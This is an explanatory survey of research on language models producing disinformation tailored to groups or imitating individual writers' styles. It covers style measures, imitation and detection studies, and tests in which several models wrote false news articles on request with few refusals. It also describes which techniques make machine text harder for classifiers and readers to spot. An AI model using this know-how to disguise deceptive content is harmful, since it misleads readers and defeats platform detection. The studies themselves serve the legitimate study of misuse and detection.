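# Disinformation tailored to an audience's way of writing: how language models produce it, whether it persuades, and how it is detected

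## What tailored disinformation is

Tailored disinformation is false or misleading content that someone adapts to a particular audience and spreads in order to deceive. The adaptation may change the wording, the arguments or the apparent author. Propagandists did this by hand long before computers. Language models, programs that write by predicting what comes next in a text, now reword such content in seconds, so the same false claim can reach farmers, students and pensioners in a different style for each group.

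The European Commission's policy page *Online disinformation* defines disinformation as false or misleading content spread with the intent to deceive or to secure economic or political gain. Falsehoods that people share without harmful intent are called *misinformation*. A false claim about a vaccine can therefore be disinformation when its inventor posts it and become misinformation when a worried relative forwards it. Because a text alone doesn't reveal intent, researchers tend to start from claims that fact-checkers have already examined. For *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) drew on sources such as Snopes and Agence France-Presse for false claims, including the claim that planes spray chemtrails. A false claim of this kind is called a *narrative*, and any number of articles, posts and comments can be based on the same one.

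### A person, a group or a platform

Many papers call tailoring *personalisation* and take their definition from Jan Blom, a psychologist who studied computer interfaces. Blom first published the definition in 2000, then restated and explained it in *Psychological Implications of Personalised User Interfaces* (2002). It defines personalisation as a process that changes a system's functionality, interface, information content or distinctiveness "to increase its personal relevance to an individual". Blom was writing about websites and phones, with examples such as a Yahoo page showing the local weather or a new colour cover for a handset. An article has no functionality or interface to change, so only information content and distinctiveness (which Blom later called "appearance") apply to text.

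Most research on tailored disinformation studies text aimed at groups rather than individuals. Fan and Poole (2003), in *Perspectives on Personalization*, had already extended the definition of personalisation to include "a category of individuals". Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, define personalised disinformation as disinformation that appeals to a target group through its concerns and emotions. They use seven groups, including students, rural residents and European conservatives. Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, use narrower groups, defined by 150 combinations of country, generation and political orientation. Many people still fit each of those descriptions, so tailoring text to a single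 person requires information about that person, such as their earlier posts.

Disinformation can also be tailored to a platform. Macko (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, distinguishes tailoring a text for a group from tailoring it for a social network, which means fitting its style and length to the platform. Posts for X and Telegram can look quite different even when they address the same readers.

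Researchers in this field and others use terms such as "tailoring", "personalisation" and "targeting" inconsistently. In *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies*, ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues (2024) collected 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalisation. One work they cite uses "tailoring" for groups and "personalisation" for individuals, while another uses "tailoring" for individuals and "targeting" for groups. It is therefore better to compare studies by what the researchers gave the model (the name of a group, a profile, a stack of posts) than by the label they chose.

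### Style, arguments and the apparent writer

The framework that ten Klooster and colleagues build on treats a message as a combination of elements such as content, source, graphics and channel. In written disinformation, both the content (above all, the arguments a text makes and the values it appeals to) and the source (the person who seems to be speaking) matter. *Style*, the manner of the writing, includes word choice, sentence structure, spelling and tone. It needs to be treated separately because it can change while the content and source stay the same.

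The table shows the difference with an invented, harmless example. A librarian wants to tell both students and retired residents that the town library will open from 10 to 8 instead of 9 to 6, starting on 3 March. Each row changes one thing about the notice.

| What changes | For students | For retired residents |
|---|---|---|
| Style | "heads up, from 3 march the library's open 10 to 8, not 9 to 6" | "We would kindly ask readers to note that, from 3 March, the library will open from ten until eight in place of nine until six." |
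| Arguments and values | "From 3 March the library will open from 10 to 8 instead of 9 to 6. You can study here after your last lecture." | "From 3 March the library will open from 10 to 8 instead of 9 to 6. The reading group will have time for coffee afterwards." |
| Apparent writer | "I'm a second-year student and I work here most evenings. From 3 March the library will open from 10 to 8 instead of 9 to 6." | "I have borrowed books here since I retired. From 3 March the library will open from 10 to 8 instead of 9 to 6." |

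All six versions give the same hours. If a false claim replaced the hours, the versions would become tailored disinformation. In the bottom row, however, if the librarian wrote both notices, the hours are true but the speaker is invented. A text can therefore deceive readers about its source even when every other statement in it is accurate.

In practice the rows overlap. Lower-case spelling, for example, can suggest a young writer even if the text never mentions the writer's age. The simpler of the two tailoring requests that Zugecova and colleagues tested gave the model only the name of the target group, so the model could change the style, the arguments and the speaker all at once. A result for "tailored" articles therefore does not, on its own, show which of these changes produced it.

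### How a language model writes for an audience

A language model is a network of units, and the strengths of the connections between them are its *weights*. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is off. The model learns style along with content, without anyone programming in rules of style, because predicting the next word of a sonnet takes some grasp of how sonnets are written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives a similar example, in which a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic English poetry can recognise new poems in that style and produce more of them.

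The easiest way to get tailored text from a language model is to ask for it. A model that has had only its first training handles requests badly because it merely continues the text it receives. Vykopal and colleagues tried such models and dropped them as too erratic. Developers address this with *instruction tuning*, which is further training on requests and suitable answers. It does not always work. In the same study, OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, often continued the request instead of answering it. When the tuning does work, naming an audience in the instruction makes the model more likely to use wording that its training text linked with that audience, and the link may well be a cliché.

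A user can also supply examples. For instance, the user might include twelve posts from a gardening forum in the request and give a subject for the thirteenth, and the model continues the pattern. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a later request without the samples gets no benefit from them. Examples are useful when a style is easier to show than to describe. They also make it possible to imitate one particular person. Leite and colleagues cite work by Salemi and others in which models drew on people's past writing, such as social media posts, to match their preferences and ways of communicating.

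*Fine-tuning* changes a finished model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The model then leans towards the style of those texts without any samples in the request. In Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recalled that after half an hour of training on a much smaller dataset, "GPT was now a New York Times writer". His remark is good evidence that the job took little work, though only weak evidence that the imitation was close. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an *open-weight model*, whose files are free to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall such a model after release, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

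### How researchers score a detector

A *detector* is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It gives each text a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by its user. Suppose a detector gives four machine-written texts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four human-written texts scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags three of the four machine texts, a *true positive rate* of 75%, and one of the four human texts, a *false positive rate* of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 also flags the last machine text, but doubles the false positive rate to 50%.

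Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flagged everything would have a true positive rate of 100%. Macko still relies mainly on the true positive rate for tailored texts, because no human-written texts tailored in the same way were available for comparison. The share of flagged posts that are machine-written also depends on how common such posts are. If machines wrote 20 of 1,000 posts, the detector above, with its threshold at 0.5, would flag about 15 of those and 245 posts by people.

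The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. Four machine texts and four human ones make 16 pairs, and the machine text scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that human texts usually score higher than machine texts. When Vykopal and colleagues ran a set of detectors on 1,200 machine-written articles and 73 fake news articles by people, the best reached 0.97, while one that its developers had trained on the output of a small OPT model reached only 0.25, scoring the human article higher in about three out of four pairs.

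### From hand-made campaigns to language models

Fitting a message to its audience is as old as public speaking, and the web let sellers automate it. Blom describes the "one-to-one marketing" of the 1990s, which aimed to give each online customer a sense of unique, personal service. Political campaigns did much the same with voters, under the name microtargeting, but people wrote the messages. Russia's covert effort to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election also relied on hundreds of people, according to *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 CSET report in which Ben Buchanan, Lohn and two colleagues examined whether a machine could take over the writing.

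Researchers at CSET tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had unveiled the year before, on six tasks. GPT-3 needed little help to write many short variations on a theme such as climate change denial. It could expand a headline into a story, more consistently after fine-tuning, and it did reasonably well in a small trial at rewriting news articles from a new point of view. It easily imitated the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, but it was unclear how followers would have received the imitations. The fifth task, "wedging", is the closest to tailored disinformation. It involves writing messages for members of a particular group, often of one race or religion, to prompt an action or deepen a division. A person working with GPT-3 could write credible messages of this kind in minutes. GPT-3 also used stereotypes and racist language in this task, which CSET found especially worrying.

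The sixth task was persuasion. After survey respondents read five short messages, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* gives the sample as 1,171 Americans. GPT-3 wrote the messages but people selected them, so the result doesn't show how persuasive GPT-3 would be without human help. It also doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, which would require a comparison with untailored messages on the same subject. CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help human operators work at a much greater scale without replacing all of them. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted CSET's judgement that no autonomous system of the time could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a disinformation campaign during the 2016 election.

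By 2023 instruction-tuned models were common, but Vykopal and colleagues wrote that the evidence on what these models could do was still largely anecdotal. They asked ten models for English news articles supporting 20 narratives. Each model wrote six articles per narrative, three from the title alone and three from the title and a summary paragraph, for 1,200 in total. They estimated that producing the whole set with ChatGPT would have cost about ten dollars. Members of the team then rated 840 articles from seven of the models on criteria including whether each article read like news, agreed with the narrative and added new arguments.

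Only two of the seven models refused any requests or added disclaimers. Falcon, an open model from the Emirati institute TII, refused 35 of its 120 requests and added disclaimers to 11 of the articles it wrote. ChatGPT refused three requests and added 12 disclaimers. Among three versions of GPT-3, the larger ones wrote more convincing news prose and supported the false claim with more arguments. The models were also more likely to produce text that agreed with regional narratives, possibly because their training text contained less material refuting those narratives.

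Vykopal and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a *model judge*, a language model that grades texts in place of human raters. Its average ratings followed the human averages, but its ratings of single articles were unreliable. On whether a text looked like a proper news article, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.79, while GPT-4's scores correlated with their average at only 0.45. This is a reason for caution about any study that leaves judgements of style to a language model, though later models may do better.

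All these articles were written in the style of a news report, for no particular audience. The raters did not assess how convincing the articles were. Zugecova and colleagues later took six of the 20 narratives and added target groups.

### Production, persuasion and detection

Researchers ask three questions about tailored disinformation, and each needs its own kind of evidence. To find out whether a model can produce it, they ask the model for a tailored falsehood and examine the result. To find out whether the text changes readers' minds, they run an experiment in which some people see the tailored version and others see an untailored one or nothing. To find out whether the text can be detected, they need a detector, a threshold and human writing to compare it with.

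Success at one does not imply success at another. Zugecova and colleagues distinguish a technology's potential to cause harm from the actual threat, and they study only the potential. They cite the counter-arguments that a tailored message must still reach its readers through the same channels as any other, and that microtargeting has only limited persuasive effects. A detector of machine writing estimates whether a model wrote a text, not whether the text is true. It could flag the library's accurate notice if a model had worded it, and miss a lie that a person wrote.

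## How style is measured and how closely models imitate it

To judge whether a language model's text "for farmers" resembles farmers' own writing, researchers need a measure of style. They count words, compute distances between texts, or check whether a reader or a program can tell an imitation from the real thing. Each method depends on different features of a text, so an imitation can do well on one and badly on another.

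### Counting small words

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program that uses dictionaries to count how many words in a text fall into categories such as pronouns, negations or words about emotion. "Not" and "never" are on the list of negations, so each occurrence adds one to that category. *When nonstandard meets standard*, a study of group conversations between people with different accents, explains that the program is based on the idea that the words people use convey psychological information beyond their literal meaning. Researchers can also add their own word lists, such as one for the slang of a particular forum.

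The most useful categories for measuring style are *function words*, the pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other small words that hold a sentence together but reveal little about its topic. Posts about tractors and posts about tax share few nouns, but both use "the", "of" and "but". *Language, agency, and deliberation* also describes the distribution of these words as a habit largely outside deliberate control, which should make it hard to fake.

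Mikros (2025) explains in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* that no single habit identifies a writer. Many people write "clearly" or "at any rate", but a set of twelve such expressions linked the manifesto of the Unabomber, an American serial bomber, to the writings of Ted Kaczynski. On this view, a personal style is a combination of many ordinary choices, so an imitator who copies two or three conspicuous ones has copied very little of it.

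*Language style matching* turns counts of function words into a score for how alike two texts are. Let *a* and *b* be the percentages of words in each text that belong to one category. The score for that category is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever text has more, and the 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither text contains such a word. If pronouns make up 10% of one text and 6% of the other, the difference is 4 and the sum is 16. Dividing them gives 0.25, so the score is about 0.75. A full comparison averages the scores for all the categories. With articles at 8% and 7% (a score of 0.93) and negations at 2% and 1% (0.67), the average of the three is about 0.78. *Interpersonal coordination in communication* applied the formula to two-minute stretches of Hungarian speech and averaged eight categories.

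The formula depends on the ratio between the two texts' percentages, so negations at 2% and 1% score worse than pronouns at 10% and 6%, although the gap is one word in a hundred instead of four. The problem is worse in short texts. Two 20-word posts without negations match perfectly in that category, but adding a single "not" to one of them drops the category's score almost to zero. The measure also ignores word order, spelling and punctuation, so the lower-case "heads up" in the library's notice to students, probably its most obvious stylistic feature, would not affect the result.

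### Distances between texts

A *style embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's style, so that texts written alike have similar embeddings. A neural network learns to produce these numbers from examples, usually pairs of texts, without anyone deciding in advance what each number stands for. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for such embeddings, describes the training of LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which several of the studies below use. Training adjusts the network so that two texts by the same author get similar embeddings and two texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. The LUAR version used in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) was trained on over 300 million Reddit comments by one million users. To tell so many writers apart, the network has to learn traits that distinguish people in general, so it can also compare writers who were not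 in the training data.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine distance*. If each list of numbers is drawn as an arrow, cosine distance measures how much the two arrows differ in direction, regardless of their length. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Each arrow has a length of 5, and dividing 24 by the product of the lengths, 25, gives 0.96. The distance is 1 minus 0.96, or 0.04. Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 1. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

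Interpreting the distance between two texts requires knowing how far apart real texts by one person tend to be. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured this for Amazon product reviews by 2,144 people. With the LUAR embedding, two reviews by the same person were 0.1967 apart on average, and two reviews by different people were 0.3713 apart. They set the threshold at 0.2648, the value that best separated the two kinds of pair, and counted texts closer than that as the work of one author. The AUROC was 0.96, meaning that a random different-author pair was further apart than a random same-author pair 96% of the time. LUAR did better than the other embeddings they tried.

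Those reviews ran to about 700 words each, and the measure is much less reliable on shorter texts. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for LUAR on single blog posts and 0.96 on sets of five. A lot of disinformation takes the form of single comments, and a result based on one comment therefore deserves little confidence. Results may be fairly reliable for an account with a long history.

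Style embeddings also pick up subject matter. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) notes that LUAR's training does not force the paired texts to share a topic, so the embedding mixes content with style, and someone who always writes about roses is recognisable partly by that topic. To prevent this, the developers of CISR, an embedding mentioned in *STEB*, used matching pairs from one author writing on different topics. However, *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) says that it may not be possible to separate style from topic completely. A model tailoring text to farmers could therefore score as closer to their style simply by mentioning tractors.

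### A description, samples or further training

A user can get a model to imitate a target's writing by describing the target, supplying writing samples, or fine-tuning the model on a larger collection of posts. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) compared all three methods in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open-weight models imitate particular users in one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They began with a bare request, then added in turn a description of the user, ten of the user's earlier replies, other relevant posts by the same user, and fine-tuning. At each step they trained a classifier to separate the models' replies from human ones. Half the replies were human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and lower classifier accuracy meant a better imitation.

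In this experiment, another language model used each user's own replies to write a description of their interests, communication style and usual topics. These descriptions made almost no difference, and with some models they made the replies slightly easier to detect. A description such as "Sarcastic, and interested in tax policy" fits thousands of people and doesn't specify how long their sentences are or whether they use capital letters, so the model has to rely on associations in its training text.

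Descriptions work better for attitudes than for style. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) studied how a model in the role of a particular group reacts to uncertain news, for example by disputing a report, suspending judgement or demanding evidence. The groups were Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and American conservatives and liberals. The researchers first suppressed the model's knowledge of each event so that it could not simply repeat what the group had said about it. The mix of reactions still came close to the real community's, and a short role description achieved this as well as fine-tuning did. However, the study measured how groups respond to news, not how they write, so a model could match a group's reactions without matching its style.

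Samples show a model what a description leaves out, such as punctuation, typical length and favourite phrases. In the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, adding ten earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Nearly all the models improved at both steps.

Samples of a person's writing do not override a model's own tendencies. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, gave GPT-4 the 2015 comments of Reddit users from two forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Hillary Clinton, and had it write its own versions of comments those users posted in 2016. In the Trump forum, 22.3% of the users had a history of comments against him, yet hardly any of GPT-4's comments opposed him. When the researchers invented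 the histories, those in favour of the candidate led to favourable comments more than half the time, while hostile ones led to hostile comments less than 30% of the time. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 tended to agree with the forum partly because it was designed as a helpful assistant.

Fine-tuning can draw on far more text than a prompt usually includes, and it can teach a model habits that nobody has thought to describe. But a model tuned on many people's posts learns what those posts have in common. Pagan and colleagues tuned each model on their full training set, which seems to have pooled all the users of a platform. This tended to help instruction-tuned models, but it made the output of some others considerably easier to detect. Tuning a separate model for each author may work better. Gupta and Ishihara cite two studies from 2024 in which this was effective for personalised text,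 although it takes more effort and requires enough text by each author.

Models without instruction tuning produced the most human-looking replies, but Vykopal and colleagues had dropped models of this kind from their tests as too erratic. It may therefore be hard to get both obedience and a natural style from the same model. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did no better than versions with about a tenth as many.

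### One hundred reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara ran a demanding test of how well models can imitate a person's style from samples. They chose the 100 Amazon reviewers in their pool whose reviews were most alike in style, and took six reviews from each. They gave six models three of a reviewer's reviews at a time, about 2,100 words, and asked for a new review by the same person on a different kind of product. One version of the prompt was minimal, and the other listed aspects of style to imitate and forbade copying. Each model wrote 400 reviews, one for each combination of reviewer, sample set and prompt, for a total of 2,400. An imitation passed if its distance from the samples was no more than 0.2648.

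| Model | Passed, minimal request | Passed, detailed request | Sentences identical to a sample (minimal / detailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 / 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 / 47 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 / 3 |

Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5% of cases overall, and no other model passed in more than 2.5%. As measured by LUAR, the other five models' reviews were on average further from the samples than two reviews by different people are from each other.

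Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained between three and four sentences each that were identical to a sentence in the samples, even when the request forbade this. People repeat themselves too, so Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three. They found 58 identical sentences across the 100 reviewers, compared with 743 for Gemini under the minimal request. They also calculated a *Jaccard score*, the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share, divided by the number of different three-word sequences in the two sentences combined. For example, Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part" where the reviewer had written "Fitbit" instead of "the developers". The two sentences share five of ten sequences, a score of 0.5. For each reviewer, the researchers took the highest score between any two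 sentences. The average of these scores was 0.33 between a person's own reviews and above 0.9 between Gemini's reviews and the samples.

Copying of this kind would be of limited use for disinformation. A sentence about how much someone loves shopping on Amazon can be reused in any review, but a new false claim needs new sentences. Anyone who has the originals can also find copied sentences easily. LUAR rated the copied sentences as good imitation, so a study that reports only distances cannot show that a model has learned a style.

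The more alike a reviewer's own reviews were, the closer the imitations came, with a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and between 0.37 and 0.51 for four of the other models. For DeepSeek, the correlation was too weak to be statistically significant. An unusual style made no reliable difference. All 100 reviewers had been chosen for their consistency, so the pass rates for ordinary reviewers would probably be even lower.

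Most of the models did badly partly because they kept writing in their own styles. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to identify which of the six models, or a human, had written a review, and it was right about 87% of the time. Contractions such as "I've" and "it's" were among its best clues. Several of these appear twice in the list of top clues, possibly because straight and curly apostrophes counted as different characters, in which case some of the difference is typography that a find-and-replace would remove. Gupta and Ishihara also suggest that an impostor has to imitate both the individual and the genre. A model that doesn't write like Amazon reviewers in general is unlikely to write like a particular one.

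Other results are similar, with exceptions. In Mikros's own earlier test, GPT-4o's imitations of a literary author resembled one another but could still be told apart from the author's real texts. Mikros also cites a Japanese study in which a newer OpenAI model, o1, came closer to human writing than GPT-4o had. The imitator's effort also matters. According to Gupta and Ishihara, one team failed to get simple GPT-4o imitations past established systems for verifying authorship, while another used open models to attack such systems more strategically and reported success rates of up to 78%. Gupta and Ishihara describe the result of their own tests, run in December 2025 and January 2026, as a snapshot. It shows how well a person with little skill could imitate English product reviews with a chatbot at that time. It doesn't show how well a determined imitator could do with a newer model.

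### Classifiers and human readers

Most people who come across a tailored post will read it for perhaps a few seconds. Tests with readers give noticeably different results on how good the imitations are than tests with programs, which use measures such as cosine distance.

In the computational Turing test by Pagan and colleagues, a classifier had to distinguish replies written by models from replies written by people. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. Writing samples, context and fine-tuning lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The researchers then had each model write 20 versions of a reply and picked the one a second program rated most human, which usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. The classifier was still right about 70 to 80% of the time.

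A further analysis found that hashtags and emojis were at first strong clues that a reply on X came from a model. Once the models had samples to work from, these mattered less, and average word length became the best clue on all three platforms. Throughout, the models' replies differed from human ones in toxicity, meaning rude or hostile language, and in how much positive or negative feeling they expressed.

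The replies that looked most human were less similar in meaning to the user's real reply. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 with a description alone to 0.20 with the best combination of methods. Pagan and colleagues see a trade-off between sounding human and saying what a human would say. The experiment didn't test whether a propagandist would face the same trade-off and lose control of the message, because the models had to guess what a user would reply, whereas a propagandist tells the model what to claim.

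Readers had a much harder time in *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), which showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions about everyday subjects such as food, health and sports. Both discussions in a pair started from the same real post. One was genuine, and a language model had written the other, keeping the same number of comments, the same reply structure and roughly the same length for each comment. The models were told only to behave like Reddit users and received no descriptions of particular users or writing samples. Readers picked out the human discussion 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had written the imitation and 56% when Llama 3 70B had.

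The readers took the machine's discussion for the human one 39% of the time, which Bouleimen and colleagues note is above the 30% traditionally associated with passing a Turing test. That comparison is generous to the models, or at least loose, because random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time here. Chance is a more informative baseline, and the readers did not do much better than chance against Llama. Longer discussions did not reliably make the task easier.

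Of the 58 readers who were right at least 80% of the time, most said they had judged partly by style. They found the machine's comments too polite or too formal, or noticed that they lacked slang and typing errors. About half mentioned content, such as comments that explained too much or agreed too readily. Some said the machine's comments were longer, although the models had been told to match the length of the real ones. These readers relied on some of the same signs as the classifiers, especially the lack of rudeness and emotion. Most people either didn't notice these signs or didn't know how to interpret them.

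A program can succeed where readers fail partly because it has seen more examples. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled replies by the same model on the same platform, while each reader judged six pairs. A program can also add up differences too small for readers to notice. Suppose that a model's words average 4.6 letters and a forum's 4.3. That difference proves nothing by itself, but together with twenty other slight differences it can be enough to tell the two apart. Readers instead check whether a comment makes sense and sounds like something a person might say, and a fluent model's comments easily pass that check.

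The gap between readers and the classifier is probably wider than the figures of 61% and 70 to 80% suggest. The readers chose between a real discussion and an imitation shown side by side. AUROC measures accuracy on this kind of choice, so their equivalent score is about 0.61. The classifier had to judge each one-sentence reply by itself, which is usually harder. However, the two experiments used different texts and mostly different models, so the exact difference is not very informative. Cirulli and colleagues used both human reading and an automated method on the same comments, though less formally. They found samples of GPT-4's comments hard or impossible to tell from real ones by reading, yet an embedding placed the two kinds in clearly separate clusters. The embedding represented meaning rather than style, so the separation may reflect what GPT-4 said more than how it said it.

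The readers' result matters more to someone who wants to deceive people. Doing so is easier on a real forum than in the experiment, because the participants knew that one discussion in every pair was fake and were looking for it, while people scrolling through a forum usually aren't looking for fakes. The classifiers' result matters more to a platform that wants to find machine-written accounts, provided that it can get labelled examples of the text it is looking for.

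### Imitating a community

Tailored disinformation mostly addresses groups, so imitating a whole community is more relevant here than imitating one reviewer. Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on comments and replies from 16 mostly political subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Raters then scored replies from 1 to 5 for credibility, meaning how human a reply seemed. The fine-tuned model's replies averaged 3.87 when it was also given the post's title and the subreddit's name, compared with 3.71 for the real replies.

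The evidence for this striking result is very weak. Sixteen people rated replies to ten comments, and a difference of 0.16 points in such a small sample could easily be chance. The paper's two descriptions of the training also contradict each other on basic points, including the hardware. The raters judged whether a reply seemed human, not whether it fitted the subreddit. The training data mixed forums for Trump supporters with forums for conspiracy theories, sceptics and Europe, so the model may have learned to write like political Reddit in general. The study by Pazzaglia and colleagues makes it plausible that a small, old model can produce a credible political comment, but it doesn't establish that the model can pass as a member of a given community.

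Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, ran a much larger test of how well models' comments fit particular communities. CARE (Community-Aware Reaction Evaluation) contains 9,947 real comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles about the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. Two Gemini models wrote one comment for each post. The prompt contained only the article in one condition, added the community's name in another, and in a third added the community's description of itself and an instruction to reason about its values before writing. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of each real or simulated comment, for example as "sarcastic" or "frustrated", and the researchers accepted 96.6% of its labels in a manual check.

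Knowing the community helped the models match its general profile, for example whether it tended to be more negative than other communities. It helped much less with the reaction to a given article. The share of comments with the right attitude (positive, negative or neutral) stayed between 59 and 63% whether or not the model knew the community. Members of a community disagree among themselves, so even the most popular real comment under each post would have scored only 68%. A tougher test measured whether the models could tell which articles a community would receive well or badly. The correlation with the real reactions reached 0.34 at best, compared with 0.57 for the most popular comment.

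Models can match how often a community is sarcastic without matching when it is sarcastic. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, while models given no information about the community were sarcastic more than a third of the time. With the fullest information, the models' rate fell to almost exactly the human rate, but their tone matched the real tones under a given post no better than before, and their sarcasm was often misplaced.

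Naming the community did not help consistently either. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it improved the match in tone for 95 communities and worsened it for 75. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, it improved the match for 79 and worsened it for 85. Wen and colleagues decline to guess which kinds of community get a worse match, but the pattern would make sense if a name sometimes leads the model to draw on useful knowledge and sometimes on a stereotype.

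The models also used a narrower range of tones. Real users' comments had 328 different tones, while the models' had between 112 and 139. Part of this gap arises because there were more than four times as many real comments, and a larger collection will contain more rare tones. It is fairer to compare the models' comments with only the most popular real comment on each post. Those had 206 tones, so the models' range was still about a third or more below that of real users. Someone who posts many machine-written comments in one forum could therefore be detected because the comments are too similar, even if each one would pass as a real user's.

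The results of CARE and the study by Gerard and colleagues seem to conflict on how well a model can imitate a community's reactions, probably because their tasks differ in difficulty. Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers take opposite sides in a war, and their reactions to a reported massacre differ widely and are well documented. Telling 207 forums apart by how each would react to an ordinary news story about the pandemic requires much finer knowledge. Neither study measured spelling, sentence structure or the other features that LIWC and LUAR respond to.

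### A group or one person

A group's style is probably easier to imitate than an individual's. A text that could pass as the work of one typical member of a gardening forum could also pass as the work of some member of the forum, but a comment can sound like a gardener's without sounding like any particular gardener's. Models have also likely seen far more text by gardeners in general than by any one of them.

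The results fit this argument loosely. Most models failed almost completely to pass as individual reviewers, while a plain instruction to write like Reddit users was enough to mislead many readers. But the reviewer test used LUAR, and the Reddit test used human readers, who are easier to fool. If both tests had used the same method, the Reddit imitations might not have seemed more successful. Gupta and Ishihara warn that a text that fails an authorship test may still convince someone who isn't reading closely.

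The data from Pagan and colleagues come closest to comparing the imitation of groups and individuals under one measure, though by accident. Their Bluesky "users" were clusters of similar accounts, while those on X and Reddit were individuals. The replies on X were the hardest to detect. One might expect the Bluesky replies to be hardest if groups were easier to imitate, but the result doesn't refute that idea, because the platforms differ in many other ways, including how much of their text the models had probably seen in training.

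The argument also covers only single texts. A campaign that posts hundreds of comments as different members of a forum has to reproduce the forum's variety as well as its average style, and CARE suggests that models are poor at variety. In that respect, a group may be harder to imitate than a person, whose texts are supposed to resemble one another. An experiment could settle much of this by having the same model write for the same forum, sometimes as a named member and sometimes as any member, and scoring both sets of texts with the same readers and embedding. None of the studies described here did so. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that models can write single comments that many readers accept as coming from an online community, but are much less successful at reproducing one person's style or the full range of a group's.

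## What models do when asked to tailor a false article to a group

The imitation tests set a strict standard because the model's text could always be compared with that of a real reviewer or forum. A request to tailor a false article is looser. The model gets a false claim and a group's name or description, and must write an article that will appeal to that group. Two large datasets show how models respond. Zugecova and colleagues built PerDisNews, a collection of 2,268 articles, in the second half of 2024. Leite and colleagues followed in 2025 with AI-TRAITS, which is about 700 times as large. Both teams wanted to know whether the models would comply and whether the articles would suit their readers, but compliance has proved much easier to measure.

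### Seven groups of readers

Zugecova and colleagues asked six models for articles on six false narratives, three about health and three about politics, including the chemtrails claim and the claim that the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. They tested GPT-4o and the open-weight models Falcon, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral-Nemo and Vicuna. One version of the request named no audience, a second named a group, such as parents or rural residents, and a third also included a paragraph describing the group's circumstances and values. The team collected 756 articles for each version.

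GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 then scored how well each article addressed its audience, from 0 to 3. Excluding refusals, they rated most articles from every model except the outdated Falcon as well tailored. Nearly all the articles that weren't refusals also supported the false claim, and Gemma 2 found only 20 that disagreed with it.

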